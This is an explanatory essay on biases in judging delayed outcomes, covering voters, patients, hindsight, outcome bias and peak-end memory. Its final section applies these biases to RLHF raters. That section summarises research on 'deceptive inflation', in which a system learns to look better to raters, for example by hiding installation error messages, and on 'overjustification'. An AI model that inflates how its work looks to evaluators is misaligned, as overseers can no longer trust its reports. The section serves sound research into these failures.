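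Suppose one economy grows by 4 percent a year for three years and not at all in the fourth, while another grows by 0, 1, 2 and 4 percent over the same four years. Total growth is 12.5 percent in the first economy and 7.1 percent in the second. But a voter who gives the last year three times the weight of each earlier year gets weighted averages of 2 and 2.5 percent, and so prefers the second.

When people judge a whole period, they can plausibly give the present about three times as much weight as the previous year. In a 2012 poll that Lenz describes in YouGov's *Why recent economy matters*, people rated the American economy in 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days", and then over the whole period since 2008. Rating "these days" one point higher was associated with rating the whole period 0.44 points higher, while the same increase for 2011 was associated with only 0.15 points. Lenz acknowledges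 that some respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of Barack Obama's term, which would exaggerate the difference.

The people who saw the graphs had a figure for every year but no summary, and Healy and Lenz think they used the final year in place of a summary without noticing. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this *attribute substitution*. It also occurs when people remember pain. Adding a period of mild pain to the end of a colonoscopy can make patients remember the whole procedure as less painful.

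Because voters had said that they wanted to weigh the years about equally, seeing the total for the whole term brought their ratings closer to their own standard. However, people may also take the total as a hint that the experimenter considers it the right basis for a rating, much as Frederick's respondents seem to have taken cues from the format of questions about saving lives. In a real campaign, voters would see the total alongside a lot of news about last month's jobs.

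A field experiment in Honduras found that people gave extra weight to the most recent benefits even when they had received the benefits themselves. *Voter Response to Peak and End Transfers* reports an experiment that varied the largest and the last in a series of cash payments to poor households. Making these payments larger raised turnout and the governing party's share of the vote in the 2013 presidential election, regardless of how much the households had received in total. But voters may have had a reason to focus on the latest payment, since it could be the best guide to what the party would do next.

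Researchers also disagree about how strongly voters favour the recent past. LSE's *When evaluating a president's economic performance voters look across their entire record* (2016) describes a study that compared several starting points for judging the economy and concluded that voters consider the whole term.

### Disasters that did not happen

Voters may also lack the facts that a total would summarise. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the results of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in each county. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought the party no measurable gain.

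Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These figures are uncertain. Given the standard error, the first could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13. Even so, the government seems to have spent too little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

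Some of the evidence suggests that voters may just prefer cheques to public works, however soon the benefits arrive, rather than give delayed benefits too little weight. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, as with payments to farmers for lost crops, and not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term. Relief in the final year had a similar effect on votes to relief spread over three years, whereas short-sighted voters should have rewarded the final-year relief more.

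Experience also teaches people little about the value of preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study of how knowledge and personal experience affect support for such spending. Opponents had experience of disasters, but they lacked information about the advantages of preparedness over relief, or had misconceptions about them. People who live through a flood learn how bad floods are, and a family that receives a relief cheque knows what it is worth, but nobody sees the damage that a stronger levee prevents. Similarly, a patient who takes drug B never feels the aches they avoided, and can learn about them only from other people.

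### Learning how long a wait will last

Evidence can also make people less patient, sometimes with good reason. In *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, McGuire and Kable (2013) argue that people with stable preferences and accurate beliefs may start waiting for a large reward, then give up and take a small one that was available all along, if they do not know how long the wait will last. This behaviour appears to show a lack of self-control.

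Suppose a person calls a helpline and considers an answer worth up to 40 minutes of waiting. The wait is 5 minutes on half of all days and an hour on the rest. Before calling, the person expects to wait 32.5 minutes on average, so the call is worthwhile. If nobody has answered after 5 minutes, the person knows that 55 minutes remain and hangs up. The caller has put the same value on a minute of waiting throughout, although an observer might blame impatience.

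If the helpline instead answered within ten minutes every day, with all waits equally likely, the caller should stay on the line. After 5 minutes, the average remaining wait would have fallen from 5 minutes to 2.5. So whether to keep waiting depends on what people have learned about how long such waits usually last. McGuire and Kable found that, for several kinds of wait, people predicted a longer remaining delay the longer they had already waited, which gives them a good reason to give up at some point. In Peter Sozou's model of unknown risk, time has the opposite effect, because an offer looks safer each day it remains open.

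McGuire and Kable had already shown, in experiments published in 2012, that people adjust to their experience of delays. Participants learned from repeated waits how long rewards tended to take, and they persisted longer where waiting was worthwhile than where it was not.

A patient who gives up back exercises after six weeks without relief may be drawing a sensible conclusion from the evidence so far. If most patients improve only in the third month, this patient needs that information more than encouragement to keep going.

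To learn from a delayed effect, people also have to connect it with the right cause. A patient whose joints start to ache after a year on drug A may blame last week's gardening. Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026), in *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, studied this problem in 142 people, whose rewards arrived after other events had intervened. Participants could credit recent actions according to when they happened, or credit only the earlier action related to the reward. They relied more on the second strategy when the feedback was more informative.

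### Evidence in plain view

People may underuse evidence about delayed effects even when they can see it and know which choice caused it. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) tested this with a game in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*. Participants repeatedly chose between two of six options, which were colours in one study and patterns in another. Each choice earned points in two parts, and participants saw one part immediately and the other after their next choice, usually seconds later. Both parts counted equally towards their earnings, which they received only at the end, so they had no financial reason to care which part came first.

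The options differed in their total points and in how the points were divided. For example, one option gave 8 points immediately and 4 later, while a better one gave 5 immediately and 9 later. A participant who weights both parts equally should prefer the second option, by 14 points to 12, but one who weights immediate points more than about 1.7 times as heavily as delayed points will prefer the first. The researchers added a small random number to each part, so participants had to learn the averages over many rounds.

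The main analysis covered 87 people in the study with colours and 90 in the study with patterns. Each made 105 choices, but the researchers discarded the first 21 because participants still knew little about the options. The table shows how strongly each part of the feedback influenced the remaining choices and how often participants chose correctly. It also includes a group who had first watched someone else play.

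| | Colours | Patterns | Observers (colours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on immediate points | 2.18 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Weight on delayed points | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| Ratio | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Correct when the better option gave more of its points immediately | 88% | 77% | – |
| Correct when the better option gave more of its points later | 53% | 62% | – |

When the better option gave more of its points later, participants in the colour study did hardly better than chance. They also became more biased with practice. The immediate and delayed parts of the feedback both gained influence during the game, but the immediate part gained more.

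This is an error by the known-payoff test, and impatience for money cannot explain it. Cotet and colleagues calculate that people in the colour study would have needed at least €1.09 worth of pleasure from seeing a high number a few seconds earlier to justify what they lost. Participants with a stronger bias were more impatient in a hypothetical choice between money today and money in a month, but a later study did not replicate this link.

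Choosing for oneself was clearly not the main cause of the bias toward immediate feedback. The researchers tested whether people learn more from such feedback because it feels more like a result of their own choice. They had 57 people watch 63 choices by an earlier participant before making 42 of their own. The observers still gave immediate points 1.8 times the weight of delayed ones, though their bias may have been somewhat smaller than that of people who had played from the start.

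Eye-tracking showed that participants also looked at the delayed points, spending about 48 percent of their viewing time on them and 52 percent on the immediate points. Those who looked more at the immediate points were not reliably more biased, and in the pattern study they were, if anything, less biased. Making delayed effects more prominent on a screen may therefore do little to reduce the bias if people already look at them.

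Cotet and colleagues think that most of the bias comes from slower learning about delayed points. In their model, each new result r changes the person's estimate V of that part of the reward to

V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. The average α in the colour study was 0.27 for immediate points and 0.14 for delayed points. If V starts at 0 and r stays constant, the estimate of the immediate points reaches 79 percent of the true value after five results, compared with 53 percent for the delayed points. After 20 results, the figures are almost 100 and 95 percent. Slower learning should therefore produce a bias that eventually fades with practice, and the researchers acknowledge that their model cannot reproduce the continued growth that they observed.

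People may instead learn about both parts equally well but give the delayed part less weight when they choose. Across four studies, a model of this kind was the best fit for 31 percent of participants. Models with different learning rates, with or without different weights, were the best fit for 35 percent, and a model with no bias was the best fit for the remaining third. The first two kinds of model are hard to tell apart because they often predict similar choices.

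It is therefore unclear whether participants made a forecast error or a weighting error. Their memories suggest that forecasting was at least part of the problem. When participants ranked the options by total points, their rankings followed the immediate points more closely than the delayed ones. In another of the studies, their estimates were off by 2.7 on average for delayed points and 2.0 for immediate ones. But participants who better remembered whether the immediate or the delayed part of each reward was larger tended to be more biased, so knowing that an option gave more points later did not lead them to correct their bias.

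The game also made participants handle results from two choices at once, and Cotet and colleagues suggest testing whether the bias persists when people see each result separately. They point out that mental effort should interfere equally with the immediate and delayed points, although people might count the immediate points twice if they keep them in mind to add the delayed ones. In that case, showing people the sum might help, as showing total growth helped voters.

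### Imagining the future

*Episodic future thinking*, or vividly imagining a specific event in one's own future, seems to change how much people care about later rewards. Unlike facts and summaries, it gives them no new information. In a typical experiment, people imagine an event such as a friend's wedding in six months, then choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later.

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles, with 3,882 participants. Imagining future events made choices more patient by 0.44 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 0.55. About 62 percent of the time, a random person who had imagined the future would therefore be more patient than a random person who had not. The effect was similar for money and for choices about health, such as what to eat.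 *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting*, which covers 47 studies, reports an effect of 0.52.

These results appear more reliable than many in this field. About a sixth of the effects that Rösch and colleagues analysed came from unpublished work, and these were not significantly smaller than the published ones. The overall effect also remained after corrections for publication bias. The effect was largest where participants were least likely to guess the purpose of the study, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were only trying to please the experimenter.

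Most of the imagined events had nothing to do with the reward. A wedding in six months does not make $100 in six months any more useful, but imagining unrelated events raised patience by 0.39 standard deviations. Patience rose by 0.71 standard deviations when people imagined enjoying the later reward itself, or the consequences of their choice. This larger effect may partly reflect new information, because people who imagine spending the $100 may think of new uses for it. The timing of the event does not seem to matter much. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) found that imagined events reduced discounting among 160 participants whether or not the events' dates matched those of the rewards.

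However, the event does have to be in the future, so the effect does not come just from thinking in vivid detail. *Putting prospection into practice* describes experiments in which imagining future events reduced discounting more than thinking about present or past ones. In one of them, thinking about the past reduced discounting of past rewards instead. In three experiments by Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), reported in *A fragile effect*, recalling specific memories reduced discounting on some measures and against some comparison groups, but not others.

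One explanation is that a pleasant image lets people feel some of the future's appeal now, and that this feeling carries over to the delayed option. This fits the finding by Rösch and colleagues that the effect was 0.52 for positive events but only 0.18, and not statistically significant, for neutral ones. Negative events had no clear effect either, though few studies used them. Vivid images may also make the future seem more certain. Effects were larger in studies where people imagined events more vividly relative to the control group.

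Another possible explanation comes from the noisy-foresight models of Gabaix and Laibson, and of Gershman and Bhui, in which imagining an outcome gives people a clearer estimate of its value. In Gabaix and Laibson's formula, an α of 0.05 a month made an 8-point ache in 12 months look like a 5-point one. If imagining the ache halves α, the estimate rises to 8/1.3, or about 6.2 points. Drug A is then worth about 3.8 and drug B is worth 4, so the patient chooses drug B. Imagination would correct the forecast in this case, but only if the patient imagined the ache, because picturing a wedding more clearly should not improve anyone's estimate of how aching joints feel.

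People can also become more patient without judging better. Accurate information can make them more or less patient, depending on what they had wrong. Pleasant images of the future tend to make people more willing to wait, including those who already wait too long or save too much. Most experiments on episodic future thinking do not establish how patient participants should be, so they can show that participants gave later rewards more weight, but not that the new weight was more accurate.

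The method may be most useful for people prone to impulsive choices, such as those with obesity or addictions. The effect was 0.60 in these groups, compared with 0.37 in others. Colton, Connors and colleagues (2024), in *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice*, also report benefits for people with higher weight. But some people cannot easily imagine future events. People with amnesia discount about as steeply as others, yet imagining the future does not make them more patient. Dubois, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting*, raise a similar concern about people with Alzheimer's disease, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

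### Which errors remain

Evidence most directly addresses forecast errors. A patient who expects the ache to subtract 5 points will switch to drug B after learning that it subtracts 8, if they believe the figure. Projection bias may stop them from believing it if the ache would hardly bother them in their present state.

The same fact does not change the choice of a patient who already expects to lose 8 points but discounts by 5 percent a month. It also would not change the choice of a patient who weighed the drugs' effects as participants in the colour and pattern games weighed points. That patient would give the ache 42 or 71 percent as much weight as the relief, and either figure is below the 75 percent needed to reject drug A. However, a delay of seconds in a game may have little in common with a year of treatment.

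A total can help people who cannot combine the effects themselves, but somebody has to decide how to weight effects at different times. Total growth counts every year of a president's term equally, which is roughly what voters had said they wanted. A patient may sincerely want to give next year less weight, and a chart that adds up 12 months of comfort would override that wish. For a government comparing lives saved now with lives saved in a century, a simple total implies a rate of pure time preference of zero, which is disputed. Anyone who summarises consequences for raters of an AI system also has to choose these weights.

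## What errors appear once the outcome is known?

People can avoid forecasting mistakes by waiting until the outcome is known. After a year on drug A, the patient knows whether it makes their joints ache and how badly, so they no longer have to predict it. But knowing the result leads to other mistakes. People overestimate how predictable the result was, fault good decisions that turned out badly through bad luck, and remember a long experience by a few of its moments.

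How much this matters depends on the question. We should look at the result to judge whether drug A turned out well for this patient, but to judge whether choosing it was a good decision, we need to know what the patient could have known a year ago. The next patient will face the same odds, also without knowing the result.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how predictable it was. The classic demonstration is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the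 same text plus a final sentence presenting one of the four outcomes as true.

In all 24 comparisons across the events, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. For a British victory, the estimate rose from 33.8 to 57.2 percent.

Some increase could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If they then win a fifth war, the judge can sensibly raise the estimate from 50 to 60 percent. But this reasoning cannot explain the results of a second experiment, in which 80 students read the outcome and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 percentage points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment,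 students who knew the outcome also overestimated how likely it had seemed to others who did not.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The description said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students rated this fact's relevance 5.8 out of 7 if they had read that the British won, and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff thinks people automatically fit an outcome together with everything else they know, so they don't notice that their view has changed.

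Hindsight bias can make a patient with aching joints feel that the warning in the leaflet was obvious all along, even if it described a small risk. A researcher who asks only afterwards may record a forecast error when the patient just had bad luck. The bias also makes it harder to learn from delayed effects, because people who do not realise they were surprised have little reason to change how they forecast. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, calls this a form of overconfidence.

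Attempts to repeat the original study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success and two failures. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect that size, there is about a 66 percent chance that a random person who knew the outcome would give it a higher probability than a random person who did not. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Its pooled estimate was 0.12, which lowers that chance to about 53 percent.

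The size of the effect is therefore uncertain for short stories about unfamiliar events. Other studies compare people's memories of their predictions with the original predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

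### Outcome bias

Even people who know exactly how risky a decision was may judge it by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another.

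The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The risk was 8 percent in both versions, so hindsight bias about the risk should not explain the difference. Across seven such pairs of cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44 percent of the time and the unsuccessful one higher 9 percent of the time. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings also favored the successful decisions.

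The effect was larger in a replication by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, in which 692 people each saw only one version. When the doctor had decided, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had decided. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so we cannot tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

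In the replication, only 44 people said that outcomes should not count. They still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought that outcomes should count, so they had made no mistake by their own standard. However, they gave this opinion just after rating a decision whose outcome they knew, and may not have thought about it much. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants defended the same view with weak reasons, such as that a success shows a doctor "has good luck with his decisions".

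Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments shows that the bias can lead people to trust the worse decision-maker. They asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for them both. A red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the other. In two versions of the story, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one.

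If every proportion of red cards in the unknown deck is equally likely, then after one red card the chance of another is about two in three, so the classmate should stay with that deck. After a black card, the chance of a red one is about one in three, so the classmate should switch. The students favoured the classmate who switched after winning. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

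Outcome bias may also affect professionals. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them little information.

### How many results does a judge need?

Suppose a careful doctor chooses a treatment that succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a reckless doctor chooses one that succeeds 30 percent of the time. A judge who looks only at results will prefer the reckless doctor when the better treatment fails and the worse one works, which happens in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent of paired cases. The table shows how this percentage changes when the two choices are closer in quality, assuming that a success is worth the same under either choice, and so is a failure. The last column gives the number of cases of each choice the judge must see to have a 95 percent chance that the better choice has more successes.

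| Chances of success | Better choice looks better after one case each | Worse choice looks better | Same result | Cases of each needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 63% | 3% | 34% | 4 |
| 90% and 80% | 18% | 8% | 74% | about 80 |
| 92% and 90% | 9% | 7% | 84% | about 1,160 |

When the chances of success, p and q, are close together, the number of cases is slightly more than

2.7 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)²

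so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many cases. A judge comparing the bypass operation, which 92 percent of patients survive, with an otherwise identical one that 90 percent survive would need more than a thousand results for each. One of each tells the judge almost nothing.

Outcome bias distorts ratings of single decisions far more than it distorts the ranking of treatments by their average rating over many cases. Suppose a judge adds two points to the rating of any decision that succeeds. Over many cases, a treatment that works 90 percent of the time gains an average of 1.8 points and one that works 30 percent of the time gains 0.6, so the better treatment still ranks higher.

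Rare harms are harder to detect by averaging. If a painkiller causes a fatal reaction in one patient in a thousand, a judge has to see about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of observing at least one death. In a smaller sample, the drug may well look better than a safer one that relieves slightly less pain.

### When the result is fair evidence

People often have to judge decisions without knowing what the decision-maker knew. A patient may never learn what a doctor considered before recommending an operation, and in that case the result is evidence of how good the decision was.

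Suppose that half of all doctors choose the 90 percent treatment and half choose the 30 percent one, and the patient cannot tell which kind of doctor they have. If the treatment fails, the probability that the doctor made the good choice falls from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5 percent

If the treatment succeeds, the probability rises to 75 percent. A patient who trusts the doctor less after a failure is reasoning correctly. But a patient who has seen the evidence and knows the treatment had a 90 percent chance of success should not change their opinion of the choice.

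Researchers can therefore separate reasonable inference from bias by giving raters everything the decision-maker knew, varying only the result, and comparing the ratings. The result then adds no information about the decision, so any difference in the ratings is bias. When raters lack some of what the decision-maker knew, researchers can compare how far their opinions move with the shift predicted by a calculation like the one above.

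The test works only if raters believe they have all the information. Someone who reads that a patient died may suspect that the doctor missed a warning sign, or that the surgeon was clumsy. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, their participants still rated a gamble 9.9 points higher on average when it won. In another experiment, the bias was smaller but still present when they specified that the doctor who made the decision had only the information given to participants and did not perform the procedure.

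A result can also be useful for the next decision without showing that the last one was wrong. A patient whose joints ache on drug A has learned something about how their own body reacts to it, which is a good reason to switch now, even if the odds favoured drug A a year ago. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more when the consequences are worse, because a court often cannot find out what the defendant knew, but this does not make an unlucky decision a bad one.

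### How people remember a long experience

Someone who has lived through the consequences may still summarise them badly. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for a minute. In another trial, they held the other hand in water at 14°C for a minute, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, although it added 30 seconds of discomfort to the same minute of pain.

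According to the *peak–end rule*, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. A simple version is

remembered discomfort = (peak + end)/2

In an earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8 worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the longer series contains more total discomfort (19 points compared with 15). The formula gives the longer series a score of 6 and the shorter one a score of 8.

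The formula leaves out how long the experience lasts, and people tend to ignore this too, which psychologists call *duration neglect*. The students in the cold-water experiment judged fairly well which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choices. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that the students were sensibly choosing the trial that left a better memory. They say that no student gave this reason, and that anyone who could have had a towel after a minute would probably not have asked for another 30 seconds in the water.

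Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same pattern in patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their pain at its worst and at the end predicted how they later judged the procedure. The procedure's length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, had no significant effect.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested the rule in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients later rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others. Over the following years, 53 percent of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, as it was statistically significant only after the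 researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and findings.

How an experience felt on average also predicts how people later judge it. In the same trial, patients' average pain predicted their later ratings better (r = 0.56) than their peak pain (0.44) or their pain in the final minutes (0.33). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 estimates and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and how people later judged it. The overall average predicted these judgements about equally well, while duration had practically no effect.

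Memory may therefore be a reasonable guide to an experience's average intensity, but a poor guide to its total amount. Suppose drug A makes one patient's joints ache at a level of 6 for two months. A second patient has the same two months, followed by four more at a level of 3. The second patient suffers twice as much in total, 24 points compared with 12. But the average falls from 6 to 4 and the peak–end score from 6 to 4.5, so this patient will probably remember the ache as milder. Patients may make this mistake even when they have all the facts, as may voters who judge a president's term by its last year.

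### What reduces these errors

Asking people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the effect from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which people could not compensate for hindsight biases even after researchers explained the biases and encouraged them to try. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, noting in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* that methods of reducing bias have worked in various areas.

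Directing attention to the decision itself seems to help more. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers drew their attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a rating. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's point of view, though they did not test this.

Seeing the same decision with both results may also reduce the outcome's influence on ratings. The students in the original bypass study saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Success raised their average rating of the doctor's decision by 0.90 points, compared with 1.36 in the replication, where each person saw only one result. The two groups differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

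The most direct remedy is to record judgements before the result is known, since people who tried to recall their predictions about Nixon's trips could not do so accurately. Before starting drug A, a patient could write down how likely they think the aches are and how bad they expect them to be. A diary would also help with duration neglect. The colonoscopy patients' minute-by-minute ratings could be added up to measure their total pain, even though their later judgements largely ignored how long the pain had lasted.

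## What happens when AI systems are trained on immediate judgements?

People who help train AI systems usually judge a reply as soon as they have read it, so they have to guess what will happen to someone who follows its advice. Hindsight cannot bias their judgements, because nothing has happened yet. But if most of them guess wrong in the same direction, the system will learn the same mistake.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score replies so that the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the formula for noisy comparisons. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.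 Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often add other material, such as synthetic examples based on written principles, but that human feedback remains central.

### More labels, same bias

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for advice after a quarrel with a friend. Answer A takes the user's side, which feels good now but ends the friendship. Answer B suggests hearing the friend out, which is less pleasant but later helps a little.

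| Answer | Effect now | Later effect | Value with a weight of 0.1 on later effects | Value with full weight on later effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1.1 | 2 |

A rater who gives later effects a weight of 0.1 values A 0.4 points above B. With β = 1, this rater picks A with probability σ(0.4), or about 60 percent. A rater who gave later effects full weight would pick A with probability σ(−5), or 0.7 percent.

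If raters choose the wrong answer, A, 60 percent of the time, asking more raters with the same bias only measures that 60 percent more precisely. A's share will usually be between 50 and 70 percent in 100 comparisons, and between 59 and 61 percent in 10,000. Taking a majority vote raises the error rate from 60 percent for a single rater to about 98 percent for a group of 101.

The reward model scores A 0.4 points higher based on the 60 percent share. Raters who weighed everything properly would produce the same data if A really were 0.4 points better, so the labels don't reveal the mistake. As with the two patients who chose drug A, the labels also don't show whether the raters underestimated the later effects or gave them too little weight.

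Training can then make the error larger. The raters chose B in two cases out of five, but a system that always gives the highest-scoring answer would never give B.

More labels help when raters err in different ways. If one in five raters gave later effects full weight, A's share would fall to 48 percent and B would narrowly win. These raters influence the result so much because they almost never pick A, while the others prefer it only slightly. A developer may therefore gain more from a few raters who recognise the later effects than from thousands who do not.

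### Comparing unfinished records

Raters often compare records that stop before a task is over, such as two short clips of a robot moving. They may judge only what happens in each clip, or they may also consider the position in which it leaves the robot. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, contrast two formulas for these possibilities. The usual one adds up the rewards r₁ to rₙ in the record:

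partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The other, which Knox and several co-authors proposed in 2022, also counts the prospects at the end:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

V is the highest total reward still available from a given point. Regret here means the reward that the recorded actions gave up. A rater who judges by partial return prefers record 1 with probability σ(partial return₁ − partial return₂), and one who judges by regret prefers it with probability σ(regret₂ − regret₁). When results depend partly on chance, a longer version of the regret formula removes the effect of luck, so a good decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly.

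Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal five steps away. In one record it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so a rater who judges by partial return is equally likely to pick either record. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first record and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. A rater who judges by regret picks the first record about 98 percent of the time.

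The two formulas can also predict opposite preferences. If the records of answers A and B stop after the immediate effects, their partial returns are 2 and 1, and a rater who judges by partial return picks A about 73 percent of the time. The best total available at the start is 2, which B achieves. The regret is therefore 2 − (2 − 5) = 5 for A and 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 for B, and a rater who judges by regret picks A less than 1 percent of the time.

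Knox and colleagues report that regret fitted a set of real human preferences better than partial return did, so people seem to consider what happens after a record ends. But the formula assumes that they know the prospects, which are much easier to judge on a map, where they can count the steps to the goal, than in advice about a friendship. A rater who judges by regret but expects only 0.5 of A's 5 points of later damage and 0.1 of B's 1 point of later benefit will again pick A 60 percent of the time.

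Most training methods assume that raters judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues show that if raters judge by regret, these methods learn how far each action falls short of the best one instead of the reward, but use that as the reward. A system that learns this quantity exactly and maximises it still behaves optimally, which may explain why RLHF works well despite a poor model of how people choose.

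The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Their usual training treats each reply as a complete task and ignores later turns of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This is harmless if the score for a reply already includes its effect on everything that follows. But raters assign the score, so it can include only the later effects they foresaw.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

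Raters may also miss things that have already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of a system's work, form a belief about the rest, and prefer whichever attempt they expect to be better. The paper proves that even with unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF then teaches the system to do what looks best to the raters, which may not be what is best.

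A record's *overestimation error* is how much better it looks than it is, and its *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks. Suppose raters see only the immediate effects of the advice about the quarrel and expect a tenth of the later effects. Answer A looks worth 1.5 points but is worth −3, so its overestimation error is 4.5. Answer B looks worth 1.1 points but is worth 2, so its underestimation error is 0.9.

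Lang and colleagues describe two ways a system can go wrong compared with the best possible system. In *deceptive inflation*, it looks better to raters, and they overestimate it by more on average. This happens when a system gives answer A instead of B, or when it hides the error messages from a failed software installation and raters take a clean log as a good sign. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever raters score highly.

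In *overjustification*, a system reduces the raters' underestimation error but produces a worse result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the remaining time to plan, but instead spends the whole hour describing the work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but there is no time left for planning.

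A chatbot could do something similar. Suppose answer C gives the same advice as B but adds a long defence, which convinces raters of the later benefit though it wastes the user's time. If C is worth 1.6 points and raters give it 1.6, it scores higher than both A and B, although B is worth the most.

Suppose that what happened fully determines what raters see. If RLHF then favours an inferior system because it looks best to raters, while the truly best system does not, the inferior system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

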